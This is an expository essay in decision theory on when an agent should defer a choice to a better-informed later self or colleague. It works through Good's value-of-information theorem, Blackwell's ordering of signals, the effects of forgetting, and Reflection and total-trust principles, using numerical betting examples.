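# When to leave a decision to a better-informed future self that you cannot simulate

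## Deciding now or leaving the decision for later

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In its simplest problems, the agent chooses at a fixed moment, using what it believes then. In practice, an agent can often delay the choice. A patient can wait for a second opinion before agreeing to surgery, and a chess program can search for another minute before it moves. The agent's later self will know more, so the agent has to decide whether to choose now or leave the decision to that later self.

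An agent can act now, make a plan, or defer. If it acts now, it relies on its present beliefs. If it makes a plan, it settles now how it will respond to each thing it might find out, then carries the plan through. If it defers, it leaves the choice to another agent or to a later self (the same agent after more observation or thinking) and accepts the result without knowing it in advance. Planning and deferring both let the act depend on later information, but a plan weighs every response by the agent's present beliefs, while deferring leaves the weighing to whoever makes the later choice, using the beliefs they have then.

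### States, options and signals

The standard framework goes back to L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023) gives a compact version. A state is a way the world might be, for all the agent knows, in the respects that matter to the choice. An option (or act) leads to some outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. A decision problem consists of a set of options and the utility of each option's outcome in each state. The agent's credences are its degrees of belief in the states, and they obey the axioms of probability. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by its credence in that state and adds up the products. On this theory, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

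An agent is offered a bet that a certain program will print a 1 after a trillion steps. Accepting yields a utility of 10 if the program does so and −10 if it does not, while declining yields 0. The agent has no time to run the program, but about six in ten programs of this kind have printed a 1, so its credence that this one will is 0.6. Accepting now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the agent should accept if it must act at once.

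Suppose a later self will have the result of a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The check is a signal, meaning anything whose value depends on the state with known probabilities. A Bayesian agent responds to a signal by conditionalization, which means that its new credence in a claim is its old credence in that claim given the signal. The check returns "yes" with probability 0.58, and the later self's credence rises to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. It returns "no" with probability 0.42, and the credence falls to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. Accepting is worth roughly 8.6 after a "yes" and roughly −7.1 after a "no", so the later self accepts only after a "yes".

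| The claim is | The check returns | Probability | Payoff if the agent accepts now | Payoff if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | 0.54 | +10 | +10 |
| true | no | 0.06 | +10 | 0 |
| false | yes | 0.04 | −10 | −10 |
| false | no | 0.36 | −10 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | | **2** | **5** |

Deferring is worth 5, a gain of 3 before any costs. The second and fourth rows account for the whole difference. In 36 cases out of 100, the check saves the agent from a losing bet, and in 6 out of 100, a false "no" makes it pass up a winning one. The agent may therefore end up worse off for having waited, although it expects to be better off on average. A flawless check would raise the value of deferring to 6, the most any check could achieve.

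### Good's theorem

The advantage of waiting does not depend on these particular numbers. I. J. Good proved a general result for decision problems of this form in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined someone betting on a racehorse who can work out one probability of a win from the jockey alone and another from everything known about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why should the bettor prefer the second? Good answered that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before choosing, and often expects to gain.

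Others saw this before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, according to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, and Savage proved a form of the theorem in his book. Torsell also names Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof uses $X_a$, the later self's estimate of what option $a$ is worth. The present agent does not know $X_a$, because it depends on a signal that has not yet arrived, but can take its expectation.

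1. The later self will pick the option with the highest estimate. To the present agent, deferring is therefore worth $E[\max_a X_a]$.
2. Choose any single option $b$. Whatever the signal turns out to be, the highest estimate is at least as high as $X_b$, since $b$ is one of the options the later self compares.
3. What holds for every signal holds on average, so $E[\max_a X_a] \ge E[X_b]$.
4. If the later self updates by conditionalization, its possible estimates of $b$ average out to the present estimate of $b$. In the bet, the later estimates of accepting contribute 0.58 × 8.6 and 0.42 × (−7.1), that is 5 and −3, which sum to the present value of 2.
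5. Since $b$ could be any option, it could be the one that looks best today.

The result is the inequality

$$E\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E[X_a].$$

Written out with states $h_i$, signals $e_k$ and utilities $u$, it becomes

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \sum_i P(h_i \mid e_k)\,u(a,h_i) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i P(h_i)\,u(a,h_i).$$

On the left the agent picks an option separately for each signal, while on the right it has to pick one option for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total net income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or give each State the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme yields at least as much net income in every State as any uniform one, so it yields at least as much for the whole country.

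In the simple case, fixing a plan now is as good as deferring. The bet allows four plans. Accepting whatever the check returns is worth 2, declining whatever it returns is worth 0, accepting only on "yes" is worth 5, and accepting only on "no" is worth −3. The best plan leads to the same acts the later self would choose, so a machine that placed the bet automatically on a "yes" would serve equally well. Ahmed and Salow think that Good's theorem can fail, but they still advise making one's act depend on the answer to a question. In their view, looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing so.

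According to Neth, deferring gains nothing exactly when a single option is best whichever signal arrives. Suppose the check on the program were right only 55% of the time. A "yes" would move the agent's credence to about 0.65 and a "no" to about 0.55. Both are above one half, so the later self would accept either way, and deferring would be worth 2, the same as accepting now. The same check might still be valuable to someone facing longer odds. An agent can rank two signals without knowing the bet only when one is Blackwell more informative than the other, meaning that it is at least as valuable in every decision problem.

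### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so wherever waiting is a mistake, one of its assumptions must be false.

The information has to be free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. A check that cost the agent 4 would turn the gain of 3 into a loss of 1. Neth's definition of "free" is stricter than the everyday one and requires that, after learning, the agent has the same options as before, each outcome has the same utility, and only the agent's credences have changed.

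The later self has to be Bayesian, and the present agent has to be certain of it. Skyrms notes that this means being certain both that the later self will conditionalize and that it will then choose the best option by its new credences. He imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then takes the option with the lowest expected utility. In the running example, such a later self would accept the bet if the answer is "no" and decline it if the answer is "yes", so leaving the decision to it would be worth −3, even though its information is as good as before.

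London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the classical guarantees concern learning about the world and assume that the agent's options and values stay fixed, which is often not true of people and institutions. If the later self had come to dislike gambling, it would decline the bet whatever the check showed, and the present agent would get 0 from a decision that was worth 2 if made now.

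Finally, waiting must not affect the payoffs. Skyrms's example comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to check that it is dry, which gives him excellent evidence but leaves the match useless. Other people can also make the payoffs worse. London and Mohseni credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing, in 1971, that how others respond when someone acquires information can leave people worse off than ignorance would have.

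The theorem is still useful despite these limits. If nothing is lost by waiting, and the later self is sound, has the same aims and leaves the situation undisturbed, then choosing today has no advantage. Anyone who recommends acting at once should therefore be able to say which of these conditions fails.

### When the later self has only thought for longer

Good wrote about observations, but in the bet on the program, the agent is not missing any fact about the outside world. The program's code determines what it will print, so an agent with unlimited computing power would have a credence of 0 or 1. The credence of 0.6 reflects computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not had time to work out.

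Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. If the program prints a 1, it does so in every logically possible state in which it has that code and runs correctly, so an agent that knows the code and knows it runs correctly should already be certain of the output. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, look for a Bayesian decision theory without that requirement. They represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a different condition of choice, so that "obvious" logical facts become available to the agent in batches as its attention shifts. A cruder fix is enough for the bet. "Prints a 1" and "prints a 0" can both count as states because the agent cannot yet rule out either, even though only one is logically consistent with the code running correctly.

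Good had already taken a step towards answering whether the theorem survives this change. A critic could object that Ayer asked about evidence the bettor already has, while the proof concerns evidence still to come. According to Torsell, Good replied that an agent's stock of evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. Skyrms goes much further and extends the proof to what Good called "dynamic probability", where beliefs change through thought alone. He assumes nothing about what causes the change, only that the agent regards the coming change as learning. This means that, on the supposition that its final credence in a claim will be some number, the agent's present credence in the claim is that same number. Philosophers call principles of this type reflection. The present credence is therefore the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how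 likely each is.

A graph of the bet shows why that is enough. The horizontal axis is the agent's credence $p$ in the claim, and the vertical axis is the value of its best option. The curve is $\max(0,\ 20p-10)$, which is zero up to $p = 0.5$, where the agent declines, and then rises in a straight line to 10 at $p = 1$. The curve is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The check will move the agent's credence from 0.6 to either 0.14 or 0.93. At $p = 0.6$, the line joining those two points on the curve has a height of 5 and the curve has a height of 2, so the gain is 3. The geometry is the same whether an experiment or an hour of calculation moves the credence.

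Thinking can therefore be worth waiting for, just as an observation can, but it is hard for the agent to know that the condition holds. Before reading a thermometer, an agent can usually work out what each possible reading would mean. It cannot work through its later self's reasoning in the same way, because that would take computing time it lacks, and if it could, it would have the answer and no need to defer. The value of 5 depends on the 90% accuracy figure, which the agent has to get from somewhere other than the reasoning itself, such as the check's record on earlier programs. If the true accuracy is 60%, the whole gain of 3 disappears.

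London and Mohseni model an agent in much this position, though theirs reflects on the nature and value of its own options. It cannot foresee which distinctions reflection will turn up, but it can assign probabilities to the valuations it might end with, and compare the expected value of its best option after reflection with the value of its best option now. Their result requires the present valuation of an option to equal its expected valuation after reflection. That requirement is sensible, but it assumes most of what an agent that doubts its future reflection would want established. An agent that already trusts its future reflection can use the theorem to work out how much the reflection is worth, but the theorem does not show what would justify that trust.

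Computation also takes time, whereas Good assumes that information is free. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* describes an agent whose solution improves in jumps as it computes, while the penalty for waiting grows and there are often deadlines the agent does not know. In the running bet, if the later self reaches its answer after the offer has lapsed, the agent has given up a bet worth 2 and collects nothing.

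## Testing whether the later decider is better informed

In the bet on the program, the agent knew the stakes, so it could calculate what the check was worth. But an agent often has to pick a decider before it knows the stakes. A company hires an analyst before it knows which contracts will come up, and someone who puts off choosing a career may not yet know which jobs will be open. Both have to compare sources of information without knowing which decision the information will be used for. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when such a comparison is possible.

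### Blackwell's theorem

A table of probabilities describes a signal completely, with one row for each state and one column for each outcome. Take a claim that is either true or false, and a check on it that is right 80% of the time. Its table is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row gives the chances of a "yes" and a "no" if the claim is true, and the bottom row gives them if it is false.

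Garbling a signal means adding noise to it in a way that does not depend on the state. A second table, $M$, describes the noise. Each row of $M$ belongs to an outcome of the original signal and lists the chances of turning it into each outcome of the new one. The signal $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ if

$$PM = Q$$

for some $M$ with no negative entries and with rows that each sum to 1. The same $M$ applies in every state, so the noise cannot carry any information about which state is the actual one.

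Blackwell's theorem is that $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ exactly when $P$ is at least as valuable as $Q$ in every decision problem. Like Good's theorem, it assumes an agent that conditionalizes and picks the best option. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that agents who update in other ways can do worse with the more informative signal.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose $PM = Q$, and someone has a good rule for acting on $Q$. A person who sees $P$ can use a random device to apply $M$ to the outcome, then follow the same rule as if the result had come from $Q$. In every state, this produces the same acts with the same probabilities, and so the same expected utility. The person with $P$ can therefore do at least as well as the person with $Q$, and may do better by acting on the outcome of $P$ directly.

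The other direction took longer to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it only for problems with two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits S. Sherman and C. Stein with the proof for signals with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and extends the result to signals with infinitely many outcomes. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a short modern proof that uses a game between two players, here called the challenger and the garbler.

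1. The challenger picks a rule for acting on $Q$, which fixes a loss for every combination of state and outcome. The garbler picks a noise table $M$. The garbler then pays the challenger the average loss from applying the rule to $PM$, minus the average loss from applying it to $Q$, with all states equally likely.
2. Suppose $P$ is at least as valuable as $Q$ in every decision problem. Then whatever rule the challenger picks, someone who sees $P$ can do at least as well using only the acts in that rule. Choosing among those acts after seeing $P$ amounts to choosing which outcome of $Q$ to pretend to have seen, which is a noise table. So the garbler has a reply to every rule that keeps the payment at zero or below.
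3. The game has an equilibrium, and because one player's gain is the other's loss, the garbler's equilibrium choice $M_0$ keeps the payment at zero or below against every rule at once.
4. If $PM_0$ differed from $Q$, some outcome would be more likely in some state under $PM_0$ than under $Q$, because the rows of both tables sum to 1. The challenger could then attach a loss to that one combination and to nothing else, and would collect a positive payment. Step 3 rules that out, so $PM_0 = Q$.

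The assumption gives a different noise table for each decision problem. Step 3, the main step, uses the game to show that a single table works for all of them.

### Running the check

To find out whether one signal is Blackwell more informative than another, the agent looks for a noise table. Compare the 80% check with one that is right 70% of the time. Someone who sees the 80% result and flips it with probability 1/6 reports the truth with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7:

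$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5/6 & 1/6 \\ 1/6 & 5/6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 80% check therefore passes. In the opposite direction, the test fails because the only table that solves the equation would flip the 70% result with probability −1/4, and probabilities can't be negative. With more states and outcomes, the search becomes a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, but the agent needs to know both tables.

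If there are only two states, the agent can skip the search. Blackwell showed that when two signals have two outcomes each, one is more informative than the other exactly when its range of resulting credences contains the other's range. The 80% check moves the agent's credence from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8, and the 70% check moves it from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, so the 80% check is more informative.

For two states and any number of outcomes, comparing the signals on one family of bets is enough. In each bet, a ticket costs $t$ and pays 1 if the claim is true. Buying it yields $1-t$ if the claim is true and $-t$ if it is false, so an agent with credence $p$ expects $p - t$ and should buy when $p$ exceeds $t$. If one signal is at least as valuable as the other at every price between 0 and 1, it is at least as valuable in every decision problem about that claim. The graph of the best option's value is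 always convex, as it was in the bet on the program, and Börgers uses the fact that adding up the bent lines produced by single bets can approximate any convex curve.

The ordering of experiments is the same for someone who only wants to know the truth as for someone with money or another practical payoff at stake. Pruss (2025) compares experiments by how accurate they can be expected to make someone's credences. He measures accuracy with proper scoring rules, which grade a credence against the truth so that an agent expects its best score from reporting the credence it really has. One experiment does at least as well as another on every such rule exactly when it meets the same condition on convex curves.

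### Signals that cannot be ranked

For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other. Suppose signal A always returns "yes" if the claim is true and returns "yes" half the time if it is false, while signal B returns "yes" half the time if the claim is true and never if it is false. A "no" from A proves the claim is false, and a "yes" from B proves it is true.

A moves the agent's credence from 0.5 to either 2/3 or 0, and B moves it from 0.5 to either 1 or 1/3. Neither range contains the other. The table gives the expected value of the ticket bet at three prices.

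| Price of the ticket, $t$ | No signal | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At a price of 0.8, an agent should buy only on strong evidence. Even a "yes" from A leaves its credence at 2/3, so A never changes the agent's decision, while B does so a quarter of the time by proving the claim true. At 0.2, the agent would buy without any signal and should stop only on strong evidence against the claim, which only A provides. A is better at any price below 0.5 and B at any price above it, so the agent can't rank the deciders as better or worse informed until it knows the price.

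With three or more states, even an almost worthless signal may not rank below one that looks far better. Blackwell gives an example that fits a quantity that is low, medium or high. One test returns "high" with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1 in those three states, and another does so with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. The second test can be more useful for some bets, although the first looks far more informative. Suppose the agent's credences in the three states are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and someone offers it an even bet of 1 that the quantity is medium. The first test returns "high" half the time whether or not the quantity is medium, so it is useless for this bet. The second returns "high" slightly less often when the quantity is medium, so an agent that uses it to decide whether to bet can expect to gain 0.0025.

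Comparing mutual information does not solve the problem. Mutual information measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average. According to Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, one signal can carry more mutual information than another for every distribution over the states and still be less valuable in some decision problem. They show that this can happen even when the signal with less mutual information is made from the other by merging some of the states before the measurement.

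In some practical cases, one way of gathering evidence is the most informative whatever decision depends on it. Blackwell considers a statistician who knows what share of a population has each of two traits, and needs to find out whether the traits are independent or occur together at some other specified rate. The statistician can sample from people with the first trait, people without the first, people with the second, or people without the second. Always sampling from the smallest of these four groups is more informative in this sense than any other procedure Blackwell considers.

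### A later self that forgets

A later self that remembers everything the agent has seen always passes the test. If the agent has seen $X$ and its later self will have seen both $X$ and $Y$, the noise table only has to drop $Y$. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses this as a basic case of the ordering. The agent does not need to know how accurate $Y$ is or how it relates to $X$, since the later self could ignore $Y$.

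Game theorists call the condition perfect recall. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that, when an agent has to choose, it never confuses two situations that differ in what it observed or did earlier. Restoring a lost memory lets the agent tell apart situations it had been confusing. This can never hurt an agent deciding alone, although it can in a two-player game.

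Forgetting removes the guarantee, even if the later self also learns something new. Suppose the agent sees signal A, forgets it, and then sees B before deciding whether to buy the ticket at 0.2. If A returns "no", the agent knows that the claim is false. B will then also return "no", because it never returns "yes" for a false claim. A later self that has forgotten A will have a credence of 1/3, buy the ticket and lose 0.2. A returns "no" a quarter of the time, which explains the gap in the table between 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B.

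Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) find in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that the gain from perfect recall can be unbounded, so the loss from forgetting can be too. For example, if a safe has a million possible combinations, someone who remembers the right one is sure to open it, while someone who has forgotten it has a one in a million chance with a single try. The ratio between these chances grows without limit as the number of possible combinations increases.

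A later self can safely forget many details of its evidence. Blackwell proved that a signal is exactly as informative as a simpler one that reports only the credences the original would give an agent who started out thinking every state equally likely. An agent that writes down "0.7" and forgets the evidence behind it can still combine that number with later evidence, as long as the earlier and later evidence are independent given the state. But if the agent later learns that one of its old sources was faulty, it can't correct the number, because it no longer knows how much that source contributed.

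### Another agent with a better signal

A later self that has lost the agent's evidence is in the same position as another person who never had it. Suppose the agent and a colleague both start with a credence of 0.5 in a claim. The agent runs a check that is right 70% of the time and gets "yes", which raises the agent's credence to 0.7. The colleague will run a separate check that is right 80% of the time, and the two checks are independent given whether the claim is true. The colleague has the same aims and updates correctly, but will not learn the agent's result. The ticket costs 0.3.

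If the agent buys now, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If it defers, the colleague will buy on a "yes", which would raise the colleague's credence to 0.8, and decline on a "no", which would lower it to 0.2. By the agent's lights, the claim is true and the colleague buys with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the claim is false and the colleague buys with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Deferring is therefore worth

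$$0.56 \times 0.7 \;-\; 0.06 \times 0.3 = 0.374.$$

The agent should buy the ticket itself, although the colleague's signal is better than its own in Blackwell's sense. Leaving the decision to the colleague loses value when the colleague's check returns "no". The colleague then has a credence of 0.2 and declines, but someone who knew both results would have a credence of about 0.37, which is still above the price, and would buy.

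Blackwell's theorem still holds, but it compares the two signals from a single starting credence. After seeing its own result, the agent evaluates the bet from 0.7, while the colleague chooses from 0.5. The agent's check was equally likely to return "yes" or "no", and the last row of this table shows the situation before the agent saw the result.

| The agent's check returns | The agent decides alone | The colleague decides without the agent's result | The colleague decides with both results |
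|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.374 | 0.40 |
| no | 0 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.25** | **0.263** |

If the agent had to appoint one decider in advance and the two could not talk, it should have appointed the colleague. Once its own check has returned "yes", the agent should either keep the decision or give the colleague that result along with the decision. Passing on its credence of 0.7 would be enough here, since the two checks are independent.

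Whether the agent should defer depends on more than the two accuracy figures. Suppose the agent ran no check of its own and instead heard the colleague's result over a bad telephone line that flips it one time in six. The agent's information is still right 70% of the time and the colleague's 80%. After hearing "yes", the agent again has a credence of 0.7 and expects 0.40 from buying. But the colleague now has a 5/6 chance of holding a "yes", in which case buying is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and otherwise the colleague declines. Deferring is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.417, which is more than 0.40, so the agent should defer.

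In Börgers's terms, the colleague's signal now makes the agent's redundant, because anything a person could achieve with both signals they could also achieve with the colleague's alone. This is a stronger condition than being more informative. To check whether one signal is more informative, the agent needs only the separate table for each, but redundancy depends on how the two signals are jointly distributed. Before an agent defers to someone because they are better informed, it should establish either that the other person also has the agent's information or that their signal makes the agent's redundant.

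The comparison is harder if the decider may have further information that the agent doesn't know about. Blackwell proved that the better of two signals stays better when the decider combines either one with the same independent evidence. Without independence, the ranking can reverse. For example, a random encryption key gives no information about a claim by itself, so a check that is right 80% of the time is Blackwell more informative than the key. But someone who already has an encrypted file stating whether the claim is true can use the key to read the answer. With a starting credence of 0.5 and a price of 0.5, the check is worth 0.15 to that person and the key is worth 0.25.

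*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives a condition, called reveal-or-refine, for one signal to be more valuable than another whatever the decider wants and whatever else the decider can see. Each outcome of the better signal must either reveal the state or tell the decider which outcome the other signal had. The check fails this condition because it neither settles the claim nor contains the key. Deferring is safe when the later decider will either know the answer or have seen everything the agent has seen.

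The same condition applies to information that arrives over time. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, consider someone choosing between year-long subscriptions to the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* who also hears news from relatives, friends and television. One subscription is sure to be at least as valuable as the other only if it meets the reveal-or-refine condition every day. If it fails the condition on even one day, the other subscription would have been better for some decision due that day.

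An organisation might try to meet the condition by making sure that its better-informed members always see what the others see. With two people, this is possible in principle if one person's signal is Blackwell more informative than the other's, because someone could produce the signals so that whoever sees the better one also sees the worse one. *Information Hierarchies*, by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, shows that for some larger collections of signals, the better-informed people cannot all know everything that the less informed know.

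### When the decision is already known

An agent that already knows what it has to decide does not need a later decider who dominates in every decision problem. It can calculate the expected value of each arrangement directly, and a decider who fails the general test may still be the right one. For example, if the agent's own check has returned "yes" and the ticket costs 0.5 instead of 0.3, buying now is worth 0.20 and deferring to the colleague with the 80% check is worth 0.25, even if the colleague never learns the agent's result. Deferring is worse than deciding now only if the price is between 0.2 and about 0.37. In that range the colleague declines after a "no", although someone with both results would buy.

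An agent that knows only the general form of its decision can use an ordering in between. Blackwell introduced a weaker comparison that covers only problems with a limited number of options. When there are two states, the limit on options doesn't affect the ranking. With more states, the weaker comparison can rank pairs of signals that the full ordering leaves unranked. Chen (2025) develops two rankings for choices between two options and for collections of such choices, with conditions that are easier to check than Blackwell's. These rankings suit an agent that knows it will face a series of yes-or-no decisions but not what the stakes will be.

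Even without knowing the payoffs, an agent can sometimes calculate a limit on how much better information could be worth. Berker and colleagues give the example of a buyer offered a used car, which is equally likely to be good or a lemon. An inspection lets the buyer accept a good car and decline a lemon. Suppose no outcome is worth less than zero. Without an inspection, the buyer could always accept or always decline, and the expected payoffs of these two policies add up to at least the expected payoff with an inspection. The better policy therefore yields at least half as much, so an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. In larger problems, the tightest limit of this kind is hard to compute, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it is harder to compute for the gain from perfect memory than for that from perfect information.

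A cost of waiting can also make it better to see the less informative signal first. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example from the statistician Eitan Greenshtein in which an agent has to choose left or right. Its credence that right is correct is 0.8, but given the payoffs, it should choose right only if that credence reaches 10/11. It can run two independent checks, one accurate 3/4 of the time and the other 2/3 of the time. After the first, it can act at once or pay a fee of less than 4/195 to see the second.

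The agent's credence in right rises far enough, to 0.96, only if both checks favour right. If the first check favours left, the agent chooses left immediately, and if it favours right, the agent pays to see the other. The order of the checks doesn't change the final choice, but it affects how often the agent pays. The more accurate check favours right with probability 0.65 and the less accurate one with probability 0.60, so the agent does better to start with the less accurate one, because it will pay for a second check less often.

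## Checking that the later decider will use its information well

Blackwell's theorem ranks signals on the assumption that whoever sees them will update correctly. A later self that misreads sound evidence can do worse than the agent would by choosing now.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and can accept a bet that pays 10 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Accepting now has an expected value of 4. If the agent waits, its later self will see the result of a check that is right 60% of the time, but will treat the check as if it were right 90% of the time.

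| The check returns | Probability | Correct credence | Later self's credence | Later self's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.95 | accept |
| no | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.21 | decline |

After a "no", the bet is still worth taking, but the later self turns it down. Deferring therefore wins 10 with probability 0.42 and loses 10 with probability 0.12, for an expected value of 3.

The damage depends on the stakes. The ticket from the last section pays 1 if the claim is true. Deferring beats choosing now at any price between about 0.61 and 0.78, because the later self then buys and declines exactly when it should. At a price of 0.9, the later self would buy after a "yes", paying 0.9 for a ticket worth 0.78.

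The agent doesn't have to be sure that its later self will misread the check. Even if the risk is only 1%, deferring the original bet is worth 3.99, because the check has no value for that bet even when the later self reads it correctly. Neth argues that this kind of doubt can make it rational to refuse free information, even for someone who in fact always updates correctly. For example, he prefers not to know the student's name when he grades a paper, because he might give too much weight to an A on the student's previous paper.

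### When to adopt a later self's credence

Let $D(q)$ be the later decider's credence in a claim $q$, which the agent does not yet know. Skyrms's condition for counting a change of belief as learning has the same form as Reflection, the principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

$$\Pr(q \mid D(q) = x) = x.$$

The later self in the opening bet fails this test. If the agent supposes its later credence will be 0.95, its current credence on that supposition should be only 0.78.

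Reflection holds if the agent is certain that its later self will conditionalize on one of a set of mutually exclusive signals. Several of these signals may lead to the same credence $x$. Given any one of them, the agent's credence in $q$ is $x$, since the later self gets $x$ by conditionalizing the agent's own credences. If the agent supposes only that one of them will arrive, its credence in $q$ is an average of these conditional credences, so it is also $x$.

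That argument assumes that the later self remembers its past and knows what time it is. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, argues that the intuitions behind Reflection depend on both assumptions, which he calls perfect recall and synchrony. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking, a drug makes her forget it. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that her credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes, because in a long series of such experiments, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. If he is right, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 before the toss, even though she knows it will be 1/3 when she wakes.

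Halpern describes a version of the puzzle without the drug, in which Beauty fails to notice whether one round or two have passed. The same question about her credence arises, so the puzzle doesn't depend on forgetting. He attributes the difficulty to her not knowing the time. He also regards imperfect recall as normal for people and computers, because both have limited resources. An agent that expects to forget the evidence for its credence of 0.7 and return to 0.5 has no reason to adopt 0.5 now.

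### Deciders who doubt themselves

Reflection breaks down even without forgetting if the decider is unsure whether it deserves trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such deciders modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose an agent wants to leave a decision to the better judge of two analysts, Kim and Lee, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Kim is 90% confident that she is, and Lee is 80% confident that he is. If the agent learns that the better judge is 90% confident in Kim, it can infer that Kim is the better judge and should be certain of it, but Reflection would require it to be only 90% confident.

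Supposing that Kim is the better judge, the agent must be certain that she is. But Reflection requires the agent to adopt the better judge's credences, and Kim's credence that she is the better judge is 0.9, so the agent cannot satisfy both requirements. The same contradiction arises with any modest decider, including a later self that is unsure how strongly its own evidence supports a claim.

Deferring is still sensible here. Suppose the decision is whether to bet 1, at even odds, on Kim or Lee being the better judge. Kim will bet on Kim and Lee on Lee, so whichever of them is the better judge will win 1, while the agent choosing alone has an expected gain of 0.

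Several philosophers have replaced Reflection with a principle known as New Reflection. Let $D$ now stand for the expert's whole set of credences and $d$ for one set it might be. Then

$$\Pr(q \mid D = d) = d(q \mid D = d).$$

The agent should adopt the credence the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Kim and the agent would then both be certain that Kim is the better judge, which removes the contradiction.

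However, New Reflection is too weak. Suppose Kim and Lee are each 20% confident of being the better judge and 80% confident that the other is. Each would still become certain on learning the truth, so the agent still satisfies New Reflection. But the better judge always bets on the wrong person, so deferring loses 1 for sure. Dorst and colleagues call this kind of decider an anti-expert.

### Total trust

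Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two. Let $X$ be any quantity with a value in each state, and $D(X)$ the decider's estimate of it, meaning its expected value by the decider's credences. The agent totally trusts the decider if

$$E[X \mid D(X) \ge t] \ge t \quad \text{for every } X \text{ and every } t.$$

If the agent learns that the decider's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, the agent's own estimate must also be at least $t$. Applying the rule to $-X$ gives the condition for low estimates, which is that if the agent learns the decider's estimate is at most $t$, the agent's own must also be at most $t$. The agent does not have to adopt the decider's exact estimate, so the rule allows for modest deciders.

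Their main theorem is that, when there are finitely many states, an agent totally trusts a decider exactly when, in every decision problem, the agent expects at least as high a payoff from the decider's choice as from any option it could pick itself. To see why total trust implies this, let $G_a$ be the payoff of option $a$ minus the payoff of the decider's choice.

1. Suppose the agent totally trusts the decider but expects some option $b$ to do better than deferring. Then $E[G_b] > 0$.
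2. The decider must have some chance of estimating $G_b$ above zero. If its estimate were certain to be zero or below, total trust would hold the agent's estimate to zero or below too.
3. Consider every option and all the credences the decider might have. Let $m$ be the highest estimate of any gap, and let $a$ be the option it belongs to. By step 2, $m$ is positive.
4. A decider that estimates $G_a$ at $m$ must rank $a$ highest, because a better option would have a gap above $m$. It therefore picks $a$, and $G_a$ is 0.
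5. So $E[G_a \mid D(G_a) \ge m] = 0$, which is less than $m$ and contradicts total trust.

This version assumes that the decider never has two options tied for best, and the full proof removes that assumption.

For the other direction, suppose trust fails for some $X$ and $t$, so that the agent's estimate of $X$, given that the decider's is at least $t$, is below $t$. If the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment slightly below $t$, the decider takes $X$ whenever its estimate reaches $t$. The agent then expects less from $X$ than from the payment, so it would do better to take the payment than to leave the choice to the decider.

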